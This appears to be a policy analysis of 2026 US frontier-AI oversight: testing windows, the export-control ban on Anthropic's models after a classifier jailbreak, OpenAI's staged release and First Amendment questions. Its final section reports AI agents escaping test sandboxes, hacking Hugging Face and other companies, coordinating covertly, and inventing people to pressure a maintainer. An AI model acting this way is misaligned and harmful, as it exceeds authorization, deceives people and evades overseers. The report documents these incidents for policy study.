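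In practice officials can test a model while the company is still doing its own final checks, so the delay can be shorter than in those figures, which add the full length of the review to the schedule. Suppose Heron is ready for testing on 8 February and its developer needs the three weeks until 1 March for those checks. If officials start on the same day, a 14-day review ends before the company has finished and does not delay the release. A 30-day review postpones the release by nine days, to 10 March, and a 90-day review postpones it to 9 May.

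| Length of review | Models under review at once | Index points lost if the review adds its full length | Delay if it overlaps with three weeks of company tests | Index points lost with that overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 1 | 0.5 | none | 0 |
| 30 days | 2 | 1.2 | 9 days | 0.3 |
| 90 days | 6 | 3.5 | 69 days | 2.6 |

Sacks accepted something like this. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he called the change from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases". This holds if a company's own tests last at least a month and officials can start testing when the company does. The release would still be delayed if the NSA is slow to decide whether the model is covered, or if testers find a serious flaw on the 29th day and the company needs time to fix it. A period reserved for trusted partners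 would also add to the wait, unless the company had already planned one.

The number of models under review also affects whether the testers can keep up. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources to review every model that might arrive during a 90-day window. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, somewhat above The Next Web's figure, and estimates that it would need at least $84 million to carry out all its AI readiness tasks under the 2025 AI Action Plan. A shorter window reduces the number of models under review at once, but not the total work. Six models still arrive every 90 days, and officials have a third of the time to examine each one.

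Far fewer than six may qualify. Sacks wrote that everyone involved had agreed to cover only a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not a routine update such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. If so, officials might see only a few models a year. But the order mentions only a threshold, without limiting it to such step-changes. Once the rest of the industry catches up, ordinary new models will pass a threshold that only Mythos could pass in April. The NSA would have to keep raising the threshold to preserve the agreement Sacks described, and the public would not know whether it had.

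### Is a month worth it?

Epoch AI's scores support Sacks's estimate of the American lead. When Trump signed the order, the best released American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored 153.6. At 14 points a year, that gap equals seven months of progress. By mid-July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had narrowed it to about five points, or between four and five months. These estimates are rough because a single model's score has a margin of error of about two or three points either way, which is more than a 30-day delay would take off the American lead.

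If a review added its full length to every release, a 30-day window would cut a seven-month lead in released models to six months, and a 90-day window would cut it to four, so the industry's dislike of 90 days is easy to understand. The loss would not grow from year to year unless waiting for release also slowed work on the next model, for instance because the company had less revenue to spend or fewer users finding faults. Otherwise, every American model would come out 30 days late under a 30-day window, but new models would arrive as often as before. The order does not stop a developer from using a model internally while officials examine it.

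A lead in released models also isn't quite the lead that matters in a contest between states, because during a review the American government has the model and China doesn't. American companies and agencies had had access to Mythos, which Epoch AI's list leaves out, for weeks without a public release. Delay does more harm to the developer's sales and to businesses that would have used the model than to the country's position. In a voluntary system it also favours firms that don't cooperate, since, as Frazier and Rozenshtein noted, a developer that takes part ships later than one that refuses. At the pace Chilson described, rivals that skipped the review could release two new models in the 30 days. A compulsory review would remove that unfairness among American companies, but foreign companies would keep their advantage.

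Supporters of review weighed these drawbacks against the head start it would give defenders. Ball and Frazier argued that developers learn what a model can do weeks or months before the hospitals and town councils that will have to defend against it. They proposed that companies lend models to CAISI two or three weeks before general release, so that CISA could warn vulnerable organisations and use an existing emergency fund to pay for help. They imagined a model with strong hacking skills coming out days before the November elections, when local officials would have no time to prepare and a losing candidate could blame the model for the result.

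This is also the best reply to the claim that companies were already restraining themselves. Anthropic held back Mythos without an order, and by June had done so for about eight weeks, nearly twice the 30 days Trump approved. But it shared the model mostly with large technology companies and banks, which already have skilled security teams. A small hospital gains much less from a company withholding a model than from a warning and a fix. The next developer to build such a model might also be less cautious, or might publish it with open weights.

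Early access helps only if someone uses the extra time. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 people, to budget cuts and planned to hire back a little over 300. If the agency cannot get warnings and repairs to thousands of organisations in a month, the review will delay a product without making many people safer. Castro's call to fix insecure software conflicts less with the case for early access than it appears to, because early access is one way to find out what needs fixing.

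China's progress can support either side. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments suggest China already has models with comparable hacking abilities or will build them in slightly less than a year. Sacks sees such a close rival as a reason to avoid even a month's delay, but it is also a reason for power grid operators to start using the best American models to strengthen their defences now. They can do that even if the models' public release comes a few weeks later.

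Frazier and Rozenshtein disputed the idea that testing and speed are opposed. They argued that banks and armed forces hesitate to adopt systems they don't trust, so understanding how models fail could help American companies sell more of them. The argument is plausible, but it supports research and published results more than classified tests, because hesitant customers would learn little from a classified test.

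Frazier and Rozenshtein objected to cancelling the order mainly because of what would replace it. Ball had described the existing practice as "opaque and essentially lawless", with officials gaining access to models through private channels on terms they set case by case. The White House had already limited who could use Mythos when no framework existed, which supports that description. Frazier and Rozenshtein also expected that after a serious AI-enabled attack a president would improvise something harsher than any draft under consideration in May. They conceded that a 90-day review was a real drawback and that a voluntary scheme can become the template for a compulsory one, but thought the threat justified accepting both.

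A rule that also bound Chinese developers would weaken the delay objection considerably. WIRED reported that the White House had put the idea of talks with China about a similar framework for advanced models on hold while it settled its own policy, and that Bessent could begin to explore such talks once the order was signed. If both countries held back their most dangerous models for a month, neither would lose ground to the other, though each would need a way to check that the other had complied.

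## June and July 2026: the US government restricts two companies' models

Ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest ones. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers. Although officials had not yet written the voluntary testing framework the order called for, many people concluded that a company could no longer release a leading model in the United States without the government's permission.

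### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale, with safeguards to prevent ordinary users from using the model's hacking abilities. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the model from answering dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

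Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to David Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein (2026) relates in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the government learned of the report and asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites an anonymous White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" and that the administration had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate. Anthropic's public statement did not mention such a request, and it is unclear how precisely officials had described the problem.

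At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

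Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

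The order also cut off the UK's AISI while it was running security tests on the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### How strong was the evidence?

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, and by that evening officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of a single jailbreak. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting sales of its consumer model before safety.

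Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later tested whether other models could do the same work and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that Fable was not uniquely dangerous.

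If Anthropic's results are right, the Amazon report was weak evidence that Fable had given anyone a new hacking ability. A foreign hacker could have got the same help from Kimi, which no order to Anthropic can affect. But officials had some reason to worry. Because Fable and Mythos shared an underlying model, only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Someone who had found one way past the safeguards might find another that gave access to those abilities.

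Anthropic replied that it had built in a margin for error by setting Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. A user could therefore get past some of the blocks without reaching anything dangerous, and in Anthropic's view the Amazon researchers had done only that. CAISI later tested both the original safeguards and an improved version and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI said that about the original version, its view is hard to reconcile with an emergency ban. However, the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders have to rely mainly on Anthropic's account.

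Anthropic also objected that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, companies would have to stop releasing frontier models. AISI's experience supports the first point, since by December 2025 its testers had defeated the safeguards of every system they had tried.

### How the models came back

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the evidence. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether Commerce had judged them all by one standard. They also asked who could decide to restore access and by what criteria, and requested a reply by 26 June.

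On that date Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him citing "significant progress" in the daily talks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that his department had assessed "diversion risks", presumably the danger of the model reaching people outside the approved group. Mythos came back before Fable despite having fewer safeguards, but it had a short list of known users, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

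To bring back Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models in a letter of 30 June, reported in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable became publicly available again on 1 July, 19 days after the ban. Lutnick posted that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Miami Herald.

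As Anthropic brought the models back, it promised to give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. Some of this continued work it was already doing. Lutnick said the company had also agreed to coordinate with the government on future models. He negotiated the terms privately, so other developers did not learn what they would have to do to avoid a similar ban.

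Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily other people could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, based on Anthropic's evidence. A published scale might have given the two sides something more specific to argue about in June, though it would not have bound the government.

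### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. On 24 June Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. The source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that the government now treated such models this way.

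OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 on 26 June. It sent officials the names of customers, and the officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" and complained that it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people defending computer networks. The company had agreed to it because it thought this was the best route to a wider release within weeks.

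In OpenAI's tests, Sol found flaws in the software behind two major web browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself, so it fell short of the company's highest danger threshold for hacking. OpenAI gave as one of its own reasons for a phased release that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model. But Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open one, so the government's request evidently changed the company's plans.

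CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release on 9 July, after a restricted period of 13 days. A source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light". A White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said all the testing and meetings were voluntary, and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

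### Had voluntary testing become licensing?

Dean Ball had predicted that Trump's order would create "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". On the day of OpenAI's preview, he argued in his newsletter essay *What Should Be Done* that his prediction had come true. He thought one major problem was that nobody knew how to get a licence. Even officials did not seem to know what would make them comfortable with a public release, so he expected them to refuse permission until somebody wrote a standard.

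Delay is expensive because developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 13-day restriction uses up about a tenth of it. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the argument. He also wrote that the security concerns were serious and that the administration was right to want them addressed.

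Adam Conner reached a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argued that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step had created one. In his view, the ban on Anthropic's models served as an "implicit threat" to every other developer, so OpenAI's consent was voluntary only in name. Conner, too, accepted that the government might sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

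Anthropic's experience is strong evidence that refusing a request could harm a company. If the officials' account is right, Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable and lost it within hours. Nobody has reported an explicit threat to OpenAI, which would have broken no law by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But OpenAI's executives had just seen Anthropic lose its best product for two weeks, and Commerce could have sent them the same letter. OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an instruction, even though it had begun talking to officials before the ban.

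Commerce's power to make this threat came from export laws that Congress passed in 2018, not from the testing scheme. Trump's June order gave Commerce no new authority to ban a model. The ban was based on evidence from Amazon, not on a government test. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised officials for acting without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger, which is an argument for better testing as well as a complaint about licensing.

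*Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) compares Anthropic to an imaginary drug company that skips a new voluntary safety review. A few patients are then hospitalized, and the government angrily bans the drug. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. That cooperation did not protect Anthropic from the restrictions, which is a more serious problem for voluntary testing than Ball's story suggests. A company has less reason to share a model if doing so doesn't assure it that it can keep selling the model.

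Testing and permission are harder to separate in OpenAI's case. Lutnick reportedly wanted the government to approve GPT-5.6 before a wide release, and OpenAI released it widely only after CAISI had done more tests. The White House official was right that no law required approval, but OpenAI waited for it anyway. That is de facto licensing, so the critics' description fits GPT-5.6, at least for those 13 days.

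Most of this pressure would probably have existed without any government testing. Amazon's report could still have reached the White House, and Commerce could still have sent its letter. Officials had already restricted the spread of the original Mythos model that spring. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that they had no specific legal authority to do so and relied on Anthropic's fear of worsening an already bad relationship. Abolishing CAISI would leave these powers in place and remove some of the people best able to tell senior officials when an alarm is exaggerated.

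Early access affects when the government can intervene. Officials were able to ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 because the company had shown it to them in advance. Otherwise, they might have acted only after customers had started to depend on the model, as happened with Fable. Intervening earlier causes less disruption, but it also gives companies a reason not to show officials their models in advance.

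The Atlantic Council recognised this danger and recommended that the conditions for reviewing a model not depend on what companies volunteer. It wanted CAISI to assess safety and Commerce to restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. Congress would see the evidence for an emergency order within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The written finding might have helped Anthropic, because the company could have challenged it, but the time limit wouldn't have, since Anthropic got its models back in less than 30 days.

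### Trump's technology allies disagree

Sacks defended the ban on Anthropic's models but objected when the White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad release. He wrote that Trump had promised a pro-innovation strategy a year earlier and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril" (quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). His two positions are compatible if he saw the ban as a last resort against a company that would not fix a known flaw, since OpenAI had cooperated from the start. But if the government can ban one company's models, it will find it easier to get other companies to comply with its requests.

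Ball thought the models' growing abilities had caused the government's reaction. By his account, Marc Andreessen blamed it on people who had warned about AI's dangers. Ball also faulted officials and outside allies of the president who had spent the previous year playing down the risks, because they had left the administration unprepared. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude Anthropic. His statement made it harder to present the order as a purely technical decision.

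Axios found a similar division among investors and executives. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors, who might now value AI companies less. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, thought government involvement was important as long as it balanced safety against broad access. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target".

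Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power only days before the ban, with protections against political favouritism. Much of the industry's anger in June was therefore about the lack of rules. Sacks's objection that any restriction helps China would also apply to a well-designed law. Axios reported two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity.

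### Is using a chatbot an export?

Export controls let the government require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited two provisions in its letter to Anthropic. The first deals with military-intelligence uses by countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the ban covered people of every foreign nationality, and Lutnick did not explain what military-intelligence use he feared. The second allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that they understood the law to require.

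Suppose a Canadian programmer in Toronto asks Fable to check some code. A computer in the United States receives the request and sends back an answer. The legal question is what Anthropic has exported. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, are the clearest example of technology that Commerce can control, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. The answer does cross the border. Rozenshtein suggests that it might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop, say, software for a cyberattack, but most answers contain no such information.

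Commerce had gone further by restricting access to the model itself, whatever the user asked. Tech Policy Press notes that export controls are traditionally designed for items that move from one country to another, whereas companies like Anthropic keep their models in the United States and sell their use as a service. Commerce itself has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the rules to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, which would have been unnecessary if the rules already covered such use.

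The ban on foreigners inside the United States raises a related problem. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as sending it to that person's home country. The rule would probably cover a foreign Anthropic engineer who handles the weights. But it applies only if the company releases the technology to the person, and Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release. A customer who chats with Fable never sees its weights or source code.

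The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers to a vast number of questions. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese developers do this. If access lets a rival copy much of what a model can do, Commerce could argue that access amounts to releasing the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software, whose source code engineers can sometimes reconstruct from the version that runs on a computer. The deemed-export rule still exempts that version.

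Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal authority plausible. He thought a ban on all foreign access might be justified if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the model from producing controlled information. The legal dispute would then depend on the same facts as the security dispute, and the government has not published its account of those facts.

Anthropic might also have relied on an exemption for published software. Fable was on sale to the public, but nobody could download it, so it is debatable whether Anthropic had published it in the relevant sense. The developer of an open-weight model would have a stronger claim to the exemption.

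### Prior restraint

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking publication instead of punishing it afterwards if it breaks the law. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would endanger national security. Courts have made exceptions. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

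Requiring companies to get approval before they release a model looks like prior restraint if a model is speech. Supporters of this view can cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a panel of appeal judges held that export licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Researchers publish and study model weights much as they do source code, so the panel's reasoning could also protect a developer who wants to put weights online.

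But programmers can read source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers that mean little until a computer runs them. Courts have also let the state regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), appeal judges agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A model that can break into a bank's computers is more like that program than like a newspaper article. Anthropic would also have struggled to invoke a right to publish weights it was keeping secret.

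The case for protecting a model's answers is stronger in some ways, because people read them for information, advice and argument, and the First Amendment protects readers as well as speakers. A developer can add that it shapes those answers through training, as an editor shapes a magazine. Opponents reply that no person decided to say any particular sentence. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Working attack code might not count as speech even if most answers do.

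The breadth of the June order would have helped anyone challenging it in court. Commerce could have tried to restrict only hacking, but it also stopped foreigners from using Fable to write a poem or summarise a legal case. The government would have answered that it was controlling a dangerous tool and did not care what opinions the model expressed. Courts usually give the state more freedom when it is not trying to suppress particular ideas.

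OpenAI's case raises a different difficulty, because the company agreed to the restriction. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a state commission that sent distributors lists of "objectionable" books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Court considered the practical effect of its notices. A developer could use this precedent if it showed that officials had backed a request with a threat. Voluntary testing alone is much less vulnerable to the objection, because a company can release the model whatever the testers find.

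No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued the government on 23 June because it had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed developers in Canada. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under laws on export control, economic emergencies and administrative procedure, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion also invoked the economic emergencies law's exemption for "informational materials", which reflects First Amendment values. A judge might have applied that exemption without deciding whether the Constitution protects AI. But Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, as its lawyers at Spencer Fane confirm in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

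Judges have disagreed about Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon. A judge in California found that the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A divided appeals court in Washington held that national security concerns justified excluding Anthropic's models from the Pentagon's supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Those cases concern which suppliers the military may reject, and do not settle whether Commerce can require a licence before a foreigner uses an American model.

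## July to September 2026: AI agents leave their test environments

On 21 July 2026, less than two weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general release, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. By 5 August, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had also reported that AI agents had attacked or deceived outsiders. These incidents made it much harder to call the dangers hypothetical. But they all happened during tests, including one that AISI ran, so they also gave critics new evidence that testing can go badly wrong.

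### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI measures models' hacking ability by giving them hard problems in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. In July some agents escaped the sandbox and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. OpenAI (2026) said that the agents involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company had never intended to release.

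OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account published on 26 August, attributes most of the activity to the prototype. Agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but the incident did not affect OpenAI customers' data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its systems and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

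The design of the test contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 problems, about 22%, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Agents that were supposed to work alone used the board to share discoveries and divide up the work, exchanging more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios. Some refused to join in, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical". Others noted that they probably lacked permission and carried on.

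In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board, and testing resumed. OpenAI's software for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Senator Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing to test, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*.

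The break-in also delayed OpenAI's work. The company paused part of its training, and on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure, its largest planned run was still on hold. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had again paused training on its most capable models. These pauses held up development, whereas the 30-day review in Trump's order delays only a release. David Sacks argued that every month counts in the race with China, and his argument also applies to the months a company loses to an accident.

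### One faulty test environment

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the runs had led to attacks on three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, a private company that runs hacking tests for AI developers.

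Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. It attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems downloaded the package in about an hour, which gave the model access to a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic reached first had not noticed the attacks.

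On 5 August, Meta said that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). The model made several changes inside that company's systems. Irregular, an outside evaluator, blamed the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Cyber Daily. Meta did not name the hacked company or say whether the model had exposed any data (eSecurity Planet, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*). OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that one of its models had exploited a real website after a configuration mistake left Irregular's tests connected to the internet.

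The number of companies involved therefore exaggerates the number of separate failures, since one contractor, Irregular, supplied the test environment in all of the Anthropic and Meta cases and one of OpenAI's. If one government body tested the whole industry, a mistake in its set-up could likewise affect every developer's models. A central tester might also spot a shared fault sooner, but Irregular worked for all three companies and did not notice this one until Anthropic did.

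### AISI's July study

AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), but agents had been going beyond the test's limits since 25 July. AISI had been comparing two simulated networks, and had run seven models on a hacking challenge 122 times in total. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the companies' cyber classifiers.

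In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet without AISI's authorization. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. Scientific American pointed out that AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a sandbox.

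The overall share of runs affected was about 8%, but it varied greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The number of runs is small. Even if the five other models all behaved alike, 44 runs without an incident would not rule out a true incident rate of up to about 7%. Earlier runs also influenced later ones, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused, so the ten affected runs are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be.

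The 8% figure also doesn't apply to ordinary use. Customers rarely ask a model to break into a network, and the versions on general sale have safeguards that AISI had switched off. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the task's limits. AISI also hadn't told agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. OpenAI later found that using the normal ChatGPT set-up and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold in the test behind the Hugging Face incident.

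The study is more relevant to the organisations that have Mythos 5. AISI stressed that the models were not commercially available in the form it tested, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards for partners with access. Those partners use it to find software flaws, which is closer to AISI's challenge than drafting an email. The rate in their work could still be far below 21%, and nobody has published an estimate.

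According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new products. That seems unlikely for AISI's study, which embarrassed AISI as much as the developers, or for the Hugging Face incident, which the victim was the first to announce.

### Can officials test well?

Much in AISI's report supports the objection that officials cannot do this work well. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable. It had no system designed to monitor tests as they ran. Simon Willison, a software developer, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all, and found their attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI that its model was involved.

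The critics' case is weaker because the companies did no better. AISI detected the problem about three days after it began. At OpenAI, almost eight weeks passed between the first forbidden internet access, in late May, and the alert on 19 July that led to its investigation. Anthropic found its earliest incidents after about three months. AISI had far fewer runs to watch, so the comparison isn't fair, but it gives no reason to think that officials are more careless than the industry. The companies also run many more of these tests, so abolishing government testing would remove only a small part of the risk that testing creates.

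Money limits what officials can find. The number of models that AISI and CAISI have tested is a poor measure of how thorough the tests were. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two attempts out of ten, and the original Mythos in three. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of five on average, a tester who can afford only one attempt has an 80% chance of missing the ability. The chance is 51% with three attempts and still 11% with ten.

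Models also did better in that simulation when AISI let them use more computing power, and AISI saw no sign that the improvement was levelling off. A test that uses little computing power will therefore tend to understate what a determined attacker could get from the same model. It may also understate misconduct, since the agents behind most of the Hugging Face incident used exceptionally large amounts of computation to reason. This is a particular problem for CAISI, which has far less money than AISI. But AISI's simulation had no defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could defeat a well-run company's security team.

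Despite these limits, officials have found faults that developers missed. AI minister Kanishka Narayan gave Parliament no examples, but OpenAI has published an example from the United States. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI found a way to take remote control of a session of ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a person's behalf, and to impersonate that person on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

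AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and met the company about once a week to discuss weaknesses. OpenAI has reasons to flatter two governments, but it did not need to invent a serious flaw in its own product. The example supports advisory testing more than licensing, because a developer that can fix a flaw in a day needs someone to find it but seldom needs an official who can block the release.

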